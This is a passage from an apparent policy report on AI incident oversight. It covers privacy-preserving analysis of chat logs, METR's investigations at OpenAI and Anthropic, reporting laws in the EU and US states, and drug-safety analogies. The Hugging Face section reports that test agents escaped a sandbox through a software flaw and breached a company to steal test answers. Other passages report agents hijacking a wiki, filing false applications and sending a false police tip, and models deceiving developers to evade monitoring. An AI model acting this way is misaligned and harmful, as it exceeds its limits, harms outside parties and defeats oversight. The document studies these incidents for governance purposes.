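OpenAI objected that the order made it break its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the case. The publishers argued that anyone who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall might be especially likely to delete the chat. One user tried to intervene, calling the order a mass surveillance programme. Wang refused the request, answering that a private company was keeping the data only for a lawsuit.

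OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025. In November, Wang ordered the company, in the same case, to give the publishers 20 million older chats with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

Wang's answer was fair about government surveillance, but it did not solve the users' problem. Once a company has logs, people with no interest in safety can ask a court for them, and thieves can steal them. A safety law that required developers to keep every conversation for years would create the same risk on a larger scale. The compromise Ezell and colleagues propose would expose far fewer people, but it would also lose many conversations in which nobody had yet noticed harm.

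### Clio: studying conversations without reading them

Researchers have looked for ways to learn from logs without seeing them. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, warned in *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) that giving researchers direct access to chat logs could cause serious privacy problems. It suggested technical remedies such as data clean rooms, where researchers can analyse data under controls, and differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person.

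Anthropic chose a different method. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described a tool that has the company's own model, Claude, read the conversations, so that no human has to. It works in five steps:

1. Anthropic draws a sample of conversations, and Claude summarises each by answering a fixed set of questions, such as what task the user is working on.
2. Software groups similar answers into clusters.
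3. Claude writes a short name and description for each cluster, without identifying details.
4. The tool drops any cluster with too few users or conversations.
5. Staff see the descriptions and sizes of the remaining clusters.

For example, a tenant who asks for help with a letter to a named landlord might become one of several thousand people in a cluster about housing disputes. Anthropic compares the tool to Google Trends, which reports how often people search for something without revealing who they are.

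The same protection makes Clio unsuitable for investigating a particular incident. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, the tool never analyses the behaviour of a specific person or customer. This makes it more like active surveillance in drug safety than a case file.

### A pilot with outside researchers

Until 2026, Anthropic's own staff chose the questions. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot that let three outside groups choose questions for the same tool, now called Anthropic Insights. Two groups came from Stanford and Oxford, and the third was METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis on its own servers and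 returned only aggregates, much as insurers do for Sentinel.

The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, which affect other people or are hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, the user set the direction and Claude assisted. These figures give an overseer a rough idea of how often people rely on Claude for something important, which incident reports could not supply. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time.

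The researchers could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. The company could review their work only to protect privacy and its own confidential information, prevent misuse and check accuracy. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that the company altered or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the clusters it reviewed in each study, mainly those that described how users got around its safeguards. It told the researchers each time and gave a reason.

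Anthropic also asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the results. In two weeks, with $1,000 of Claude credits, they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project but could not identify anyone. This is reassuring, though a determined attacker might spend more time and money.

### What outsiders cannot check

Dropping small clusters protects users but also hides rare harms. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic's aim for Clio was that no cluster should represent fewer than 1,000 users. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, which would be alarming in a popular product, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 250 such conversations. With a minimum of 1,000 users, the tool would drop them all. In a sample that size, a harm would have to appear in at least 0.4 per cent of conversations to be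 visible. After the Imperial College test, Anthropic said it would raise its minimums substantially in future studies, which will make this problem worse.

An overseer could avoid the problem by asking for a sample of only the conversations that a classifier had flagged. Anthropic recommends something similar for studies of harmful behaviour. But the overseer would then depend on the classifier to find the harm.

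Claude's classification of each conversation can also be wrong in ways that are hard to detect. A badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and Anthropic removed one question from the Oxford results for this reason. The researchers could test their questions beforehand on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations that they could read, but some questions that worked there failed on real Claude data. If a question asks Claude to find a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. Anthropic warns that the descriptions also sometimes overstate safety issues, so these errors do not always favour the company.

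A more basic limit is that Anthropic draws the sample, and the researchers had no independent way to confirm that it was random or complete. The pilot also excluded use of Claude through Team and Enterprise accounts and through the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own products. Many of the agents with access to companies' files and money probably run through those accounts or the API.

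The results are shares of a sample, so they do not provide an exposure denominator, and they do not cover what happened after a conversation ended. Each study used a new sample, so nobody could follow the same users over time the way the French researchers followed patients on benfluorex.

The method is slow for a fast-moving industry. The partnerships began in February 2026, and two of the three groups were still writing up their findings when Anthropic announced the pilot's results in August. Anthropic describes the work as resource-intensive and has not decided how far it can expand the programme.

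### METR's investigation at OpenAI

Investigators cannot explain an individual serious incident from aggregate data. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents were responsible. It then invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved.

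METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of its access to OpenAI's data. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The company had planned for two days but invited them back twice, first to clear up questions about the data and then to supply a fuller set of transcripts. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents at work, including the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models.

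OpenAI limited the scope of METR's review to the period from 26 June to 13 July and seven agreed questions. This excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general terms of the engagement. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR stated that its public report left out nothing else important to its conclusions, except where noted.

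The researchers could not read all the transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI to analyse them. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the web forum LessWrong objected that one of the models involved in the incident had done this analysis, and that METR had no access to the model responsible for most of the activity. These are serious limitations, but the reader's comparison with a cover-up seems unfair, since the company twice extended the visit and supplied more data.

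OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. The report mentions outside advisers including the security company CrowdStrike, which helped validate the main findings. Forlini (2026) noticed in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omitted the prompt its researchers had given the agents. Prompts are among the most basic records on Ezell and colleagues' list.

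OpenAI admitted METR by choice, whatever the law required it to report. METR acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this concern influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stood by its conclusions, and its openness about the pressure makes them easier to trust. FDA inspectors do not face the same pressure, because they do not depend on drug companies to invite them back.

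### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR was beginning to receive "employee-like access", and that it wanted evaluators to understand its systems about as well as the company itself did.

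METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on very different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under an older agreement. They saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage, though it did neither. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more internal data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

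That second review was part of a larger assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw data on benchmark scores, computing for training, staff numbers and use of AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's description of other material, including measurements from several stages of training and forecasts for a future model.

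| | OpenAI, August 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One incident | The pace of the company's AI research |
| Time | Six days at the offices | Eleven weeks |
| Main evidence | About 1,300 transcripts of agents at work | Internal research data and about 15 interviews |
| Company's right to redact | Any non-public information except the general terms | Any non-public information |
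| Effect on the public report | METR paraphrased some reasoning | METR left out most of its most informative evidence |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public can check part of the evidence. Scores on Anthropic's version of a public capabilities index were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate was 1.4 times the earlier rate.

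But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

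Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how a company trains its models are among the trade secrets competitors most want. But it is a reason to limit publication, not inspection, and METR saw the material without giving it to rivals.

METR found several plausible interpretations of much of the redacted evidence, and neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. Other researchers might have interpreted it differently, as happened with the trials of Tamiflu and rosiglitazone. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on judgements that others cannot examine. On this view, trusted inspectors are useful for checking facts but cannot replace open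 scientific argument.

Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that most information about AI and its risks has come from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for allowing the assessment and accepts the redactions as a trade-off, but wants Congress to subpoena the full report. A subpoena would bypass the company's right to redact but would not by itself create a lasting right of access.

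The assessment is also only a partial precedent for access to deployment data. METR examined how Anthropic develops its models, including how its staff use them, and did not try to count harms among the public.

### METR's proposals for root-cause investigations

Shortly after the Hugging Face incident became public, METR proposed a more regular system, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Companies would log every case in which an agent clearly acts against the intentions of its users or developers, and would investigate the worst cases in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. METR had already documented 44 such cases at the four companies in its pilot.

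An investigation would first establish what happened, which models and safeguards were involved, whether the agent tried to deceive anyone and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. It would then look for the cause. For example, a stage of training might have rewarded similar behaviour, in which case the company's planned repair might not address the cause.

To find out, METR wants researchers to be able to:

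- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- read complete transcripts
- interview staff
- search the training data with automated classifiers, for example to count how often similar incidents occurred during training.

The most thorough investigations would also use ablation, which here means removing part of the training data, retraining the model and measuring how its behaviour changes. The retraining can be expensive.

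OpenAI's August terms gave METR some of this access, including transcripts and conversations with staff, but excluded the earlier incidents during training, where METR proposes looking for a cause. The researchers could describe in detail what the agents did and the reasons the agents wrote down, but had much less evidence to explain how training had produced that behaviour.

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and a narrower first report to give the public basic facts sooner. An investigation of that length would outlast a 30-day deletion schedule. The developer would have to preserve the relevant logs and a working copy of the model as soon as it learned of the incident.

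## What AI laws now entitle authorities to see

METR read OpenAI's transcripts at OpenAI's invitation. A government that wants such records without a company's consent needs a law, and until recently few existed. In July 2025, according to Wei and Heim, only China and the European Union required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI. California, New York and Illinois have since passed reporting laws, which mostly entitle officials to a short notice after something has gone badly wrong. The EU can also demand the underlying records, but it has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models only since August 2026.

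### The rules compared

The EU's AI Act has two systems for reporting serious incidents. The first covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires providers of these models to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines and lists what the reports should contain. The second system covers high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device.

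The state laws are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. They share a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

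| | EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | EU, high-risk systems | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | December 2027 for most | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Who reports | The model's provider | The system's provider | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | As California | As California |
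| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest cases | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | As New York |
| Content | Under the Code: events, harm, causes, the model's role, the response | An initial report, which may be incomplete, then a full one | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | As California | Nearly as California |
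| Retention | Incident records for five years under the Code | System logs for at least six months | Unredacted versions of published documents for five years | As California | As California, plus audit reports for the model's life and five years after |
| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets | Officials must protect trade secrets | Reports exempt from public-records requests | As California | As California, and auditors' papers too |
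| Power to demand more | Documents, other information, access to the model | Documents and logs | None in the reporting rules | None in the reporting rules | None in the reporting rules, but a yearly auditor gets access |

Under the Code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. All three state laws also require a developer to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

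The EU's rules for high-risk systems come closest to pharmacovigilance. A provider must collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its life, and must also give an authority any automatic logs it controls on a reasoned request. This is the clearest right to raw logs in any of these laws, but it will not cover an ordinary chatbot unless somebody uses it for a high-risk purpose. The EU postponed its high-risk rules in 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for one of these rules, an impact assessment that some organisations must complete before using a high-risk system. The monitoring duties apply to the same legal category of system, so in practice they should start then too. AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate has until August 2028.

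### What the states count as an incident

The three states define a critical safety incident identically. It is any one of these events:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

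"Catastrophic" means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and a patient dies. No one has stolen the model or lost control of it, so the developer does not have to tell any of the three states. If the same fault killed a thousand patients in separate conversations, the developer would probably still not have to report it, because no single incident would reach the threshold. A harm like the extra heart attacks from Vioxx could therefore continue for years without a report. In the EU, by contrast, one death that a model indirectly caused can count as a serious incident. A drug company must report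 even a single reaction if it is serious and unexpected.

The states require every frontier developer to report incidents, including those with little revenue. But the fines in New York and Illinois apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A well-funded start-up below that threshold that trained a very large model would have to report an incident but would face no fine under these laws for failing to report it.

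### What reaches a state office

A developer can meet the state laws' reporting requirements with a few sentences. None of the three reporting sections gives the office that receives the reports power to demand logs, or requires the developer to keep them. New York requires large developers to name a contact for official inquiries but doesn't specify what the contact must hand over. A state attorney general who sued could seek logs as evidence, but would first need grounds to suspect a violation, and the developer might have deleted the logs by then. New York's oversight office can write rules, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, so it may be able to ask for more detail.

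In all three states, anyone may report a critical safety incident, much as patients can report drug reactions. But they must explain on the form why the incident qualifies, and a member of the public will rarely know whether a model deceived its developer. Employees are more likely to know, and California and Illinois protect staff who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public.

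Large developers must also send the state, normally every three months, summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries will probably be the states' best source of information on unreleased models. New York may pass them to other government bodies. The clauses in California and Illinois that authorise sharing mention incident reports but not these summaries. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, find such limits confusing, because the summaries are among the most likely sources of information relevant to national security. California may share incident reports with its legislature and governor, other state agencies and the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

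The public will see very little. All three states exempt entire incident reports from their public-records laws, even details that could hardly be trade secrets, such as the date. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, makes a drug company justify each passage it wants to withhold from a trial report. An exemption is not a promise never to publish, but developers may treat it as one, and such promises left the US government no longer free to publish pesticide data. Instead of the reports, each state will publish anonymised totals once a year. California will start in 2027, according to a California Legislature (2025) analysis of the bill, followed by New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. The totals may well be zero because the threshold for reporting is so high.

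### The Illinois audit

The governor of Illinois signed the state's act on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first to require independent safety audits of frontier models. From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must get all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published. The developer may require auditors to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

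METR had no comparable right at OpenAI or Anthropic. But the audit is meant to check whether a developer follows its published safety framework and the Act's transparency rules. It might show that a company ignored its own procedure for handling incidents, but not how often incidents happen or why.

The state may also see less than the auditor. The developer sends officials a redacted copy of the auditor's report and can make the same redactions, including for trade secrets, when officials request access. But another clause exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some. A court may eventually have to decide whether officials are entitled to an unredacted copy.

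### What the EU can ask for

The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to check compliance with the Act. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and their access may include source code. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Latham & Watkins gives the same maximum for failing to report incidents.

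The Commission has begun to use the first of these powers. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), reports that by 29 August 2026 the Commission had sent requests about systemic risk to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

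No state reporting rule provides for questions like these. But the answers still come from the companies. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing and test results.

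### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

The breach of July 2026 began as a test of how well OpenAI's agents could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

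Nobody died or suffered an injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion. That left only the fourth type of incident in the state laws, deception of the developer. Writing in July, before the outside investigations, Arnold and Llerena went through its conditions:

- **Deception against the developer.** The agents tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every means available, and it was not yet public whether they had tried to hide it.
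- **Outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour.** This was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** This was the hardest to satisfy, since a breach with limited costs and no injuries is a long way from mass casualties.

California officials later said that the incident fell below the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI policy research group. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the incident would probably have fallen below their thresholds too, had their laws been in force. The third condition is also badly suited to a first report, because a developer often cannot tell whether an incident shows increased risk until someone has investigated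 it, and the report is supposed to help officials decide whether to investigate.

OpenAI did notify the EU. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to notify anyone. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Many of these terms are vague or undefined. The Commission has stated that cybersecurity breaches count too, but its guidance is not binding.

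Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Their worry is plausible because an agent might escape without causing harm that anyone can measure as serious, or the escaped agent might run on an unreleased model.

The second possibility matters because the duties in Article 55 apply once a provider places a model on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or development before release. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that OpenAI described the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach as an internal research model. A second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had apparently been released, which may have strengthened the case for reporting. *You Don't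 Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that even models a company never releases may fall under the Act. Until a court or the Commission settles this, a developer whose research model escapes can argue that it doesn't have to report the incident.

The state laws do cover unreleased models, and their report forms include a question about whether an incident involved internal use, but they set a much higher threshold for harm. An unreleased model that breaks into a company without injuring anyone could therefore fall outside both systems.

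OpenAI's other incidents suggest that reporting already depends partly on the company's judgement. It filed an EU report after its agents hijacked a German wiki, although they stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, it filed no formal report on an incident known as RubyGems, though the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. OpenAI may have had good reasons to treat the two differently, but a company that wanted to report as little as possible could interpret the reporting rules narrowly every time.

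### Washington's demand for disclosure

The United States has no federal law that generally requires developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists older rules that sometimes apply. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. If a model does something alarming in a test but causes neither kind of incident, the developer may have no clear duty to tell anyone. Congress is considering a bill that would require reports of behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

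In October 2026, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Anthropic had just revealed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after the practice version failed to load. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the task force then put a senior defence official in charge of designing a reporting process, and a day later the standards agency NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for developers.

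These practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and so compromises the limits its operator set, whether or not anybody outside the company is affected. The Hugging Face breach would clearly qualify. The practices also define near misses, set up channels for reporting them, and advise developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and investigate root causes.

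On paper this is the best reporting rule in the United States, but companies don't have to follow it. On 30 November Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report such breakouts, even though the task force's demand sounds compulsory. A developer that wants good relations with the White House will probably comply anyway, at least while the administration remains interested.

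Even a binding deadline would help only after the developer knew what had happened. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, the company detected it in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. Most of that delay came before a deadline running from discovery would have started. OpenAI, by contrast, knew about its breach of an Australian government health portal and waited a month before telling the government. A 72-hour rule could have helped in that case if it had covered the incident and required notice to Australia. Under the state laws, the ordinary report goes to a state office, and the developer does not have to tell the victim.

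### What GovAI would add

GovAI makes seven recommendations. Existing rules already cover parts of most of them:

| GovAI's recommendation | Nearest existing rule |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | The federal practices invite them; the EU Code asks for them only if they relate to a serious incident |
| Include training, testing and internal use | State laws do, above their threshold; the EU's position is disputed |
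| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | The EU may appoint experts to evaluate a model, but need not |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | None |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | The EU's log rule for high-risk systems; advice in the federal practices |
| Test legal protection for early, candid reports | The EU treats a report as no admission of wrongdoing, but gives no immunity |
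| Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share lessons | EU reports must cover possible corrective measures; states publish yearly totals |

The fourth recommendation is easy to overlook, but an outsider who cannot tell whose agent attacked them does not know which company to contact.

None of the seven recommendations mentions usage totals, and no law in the comparison requires developers to report them regularly. The EU treats the number of users as one factor in deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, and the Commission could probably request the figure when checking a company's compliance. The states' reporting rules give officials no similar way to obtain it. Without usage totals as a denominator, officials cannot compare the risks of two models, however carefully each case is investigated.

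### The case for narrow triggers

California's legislature wrote some of its reasons for caution into SB 53. It wanted targeted measures that balance AI's benefits against its risks, and to warn officials about the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. Near misses are also hard to define. If every command that a safety filter blocked counted as one, a few developers could send thousands of reports a day.

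This objection is stronger for consumer products than for agents that escape their limits. For now, a small office could handle even ten times the 44 cases METR documented at four companies. Harmful chatbot conversations could be far more numerous, and officials would need to group or sample them.

A duty that begins only when a company completes a risk assessment also gives the company a reason to assess less. Arnold and Llerena would address this by setting minimum standards for assessments and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. Candid reports can also expose companies to legal action. Hoefer observes that a report explaining which safeguard failed and when engineers knew could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. Prosecution for hacking seems unlikely, because the main federal computer-crime law requires proof of intent, but civil claims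 and action by regulators are still possible. GovAI proposes legal protection to address this fear, though such protection could also shield a careless company.

These are good reasons to limit what a company must do after an incident, but weaker reasons to keep the present reporting threshold, because a state report requires so little. Arnold and Llerena would keep the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures and require a simple notice for a wider range of incidents. They would also let regulators revise the categories as they learn which events matter.

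The narrow trigger also works against the purpose of California's law, SB 53. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and others, the law is meant to produce evidence about AI's risks for later policy, and California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. By the end of November 2026, agents had broken into several organisations, but none of these incidents had clearly met the reporting threshold.

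## Which drug-safety provisions could work for frontier AI

Drug monitoring has depended on conditions that AI may lack, including a licence that the regulator can withdraw and doctors who notice when a patient reacts badly. The table lists six provisions, the condition each depends on, and the main change each would need to work for frontier AI.

| Provision | What it relied on in drug law | Does AI have this? | Main change needed |
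|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic report with an exposure estimate | A company that can estimate how many people use its product | Yes for hosted models; no for downloaded weights | Agreed units of use |
| Qualified person and master file | One licence holder responsible for the whole safety system | Mostly | Include hosts and contractors |
| Required studies | A regulator that can punish delay | In some places | Faster studies and larger penalties |
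| Compulsory case reports | Doctors and patients who connect a harm with a product | Partly | Report on suspicion, with the model version |
| Distributed queries | Data holders with no stake in the product | Rarely | Use customers' records, or check the developer's answers |
| Disclosure with narrow redaction | Reports of limited length that a company can make anonymous | Yes for reports; no for raw logs | Leave out conversations |

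### Periodic reports and the exposure estimate

Besides case reports on individual patients, drug companies must regularly compile all their evidence on a drug in a periodic benefit-risk evaluation report. EMA's *ICH guideline E2C (R2) on periodic benefit-risk evaluation report (PBRER)* (2013) gives the international format. The company summarises what it has learned since its last report and considers it alongside everything known since the drug was first approved anywhere in the world. It lists the restrictions regulators have imposed and the safety signals it is investigating or has closed, then weighs the drug's risks against its benefits. If it has no information for a section, it must state this so that readers can tell a lack of evidence from an omission.

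The company also estimates how many people have taken the drug, both since the last report and in total. It should count patients if it can. Otherwise it may use patient-days or prescriptions, or sales figures such as tonnes or tablets only if it has nothing better. It explains its method, and if the method changes, it gives calculations using both the old and new methods so that readers don't mistake a new way of counting for a change in use. It normally breaks the figures down by age, sex, dose, region and reason for treatment.

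An AI developer that hosts its own model could produce such figures more easily than a drug company, because its servers record each session. Without them, incident counts can be badly misleading. Suppose two developers report how often their agents deleted a user's files by mistake:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 40 | 10 |
| Agent sessions | 2 billion | 100 million |
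| Incidents per million sessions | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Average actions per session | 10 | 50 |
| Incidents per million actions | 0.002 | 0.002 |

B filed a quarter as many reports as A, but its rate per session is five times as high. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95 per cent interval for that ratio runs from about 2.5 to 10. However, B's agents do longer jobs, and A and B have the same rate per action. A customer might care more about the risk per job and an engineer about the risk per action, so an overseer should ask for both rates. The overseer should also copy the drug guideline's rules on explaining a method and keeping to it.

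The comparison also depends on how thoroughly each developer monitors for incidents. If A's monitoring catches one in five incidents and B's catches all of them, A actually had 200 incidents, and the two have the same rate per session. A periodic report on AI would therefore also need to describe the monitoring, including what share of sessions it covers and how many planted test cases it misses.

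People already interpret AI incident counts without data on how much AI is used. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite counts of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and take the increase as a sign that deployment is outpacing safety work. They may be right, but the count rose about 2.4-fold, and if AI use grew faster than that, the number of incidents per use fell.

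One argument for copying drug safety's breakdown of data by age is that companies test AI systems as if every user were a typical adult, although children and old people are the most vulnerable. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how a US database of vaccine reactions helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. The finding led to a warning and new dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17, a group whose risk an overall average could easily have hidden. But chatbot developers often don't know how old their users are, and demanding proof of age would create a new privacy problem. Breaking usage down by product, region and type of task would be easier to start with.

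The benefit half of the report is harder to apply to AI. A drug company weighs benefits and risks for each approved use, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, none of them formally approved. Developers could assess broad categories such as coding and health questions, though their accounts of the benefits might be promotional. At first, an overseer would probably learn more from reports limited to usage, harms and safety changes.

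Periodic reports are also too slow for emergencies. EMA does not intend them for discovering new dangers or first notifying regulators of them, and companies must send urgent findings separately. AI companies would likewise have to send prompt incident notices in addition to quarterly reports.

### The qualified person and the master file

Every company licensed to sell a drug in the EU must have a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance. Under *Directive 2001/83/EC* (European Parliament and Council, 2001), this person must live and work in the EU, and must set up and maintain the company's monitoring system. The company must give regulators the person's name and contact details. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 520/2012* (European Commission, 2012) adds that the company must give the person enough authority to influence how the system works.

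The company must also keep a pharmacovigilance system master file, which describes how it monitors the safety of its drugs. The file covers:

- who is responsible, and who takes over when that person is away
- where staff collect and assess case reports
- which databases hold safety information, and whether they are fit for the purpose
- how the company decides that a risk requires action
- which tasks it has given to contractors
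- which audits it has completed or planned
- most changes to the file in the past five years, with dates and names.

When an audit finds a problem, the company must put a note of the main findings in the file and can remove it only after fixing the problem. The file must be "permanently and immediately available for inspection", so an inspector can find out at the start of an inspection which records exist and who controls them.

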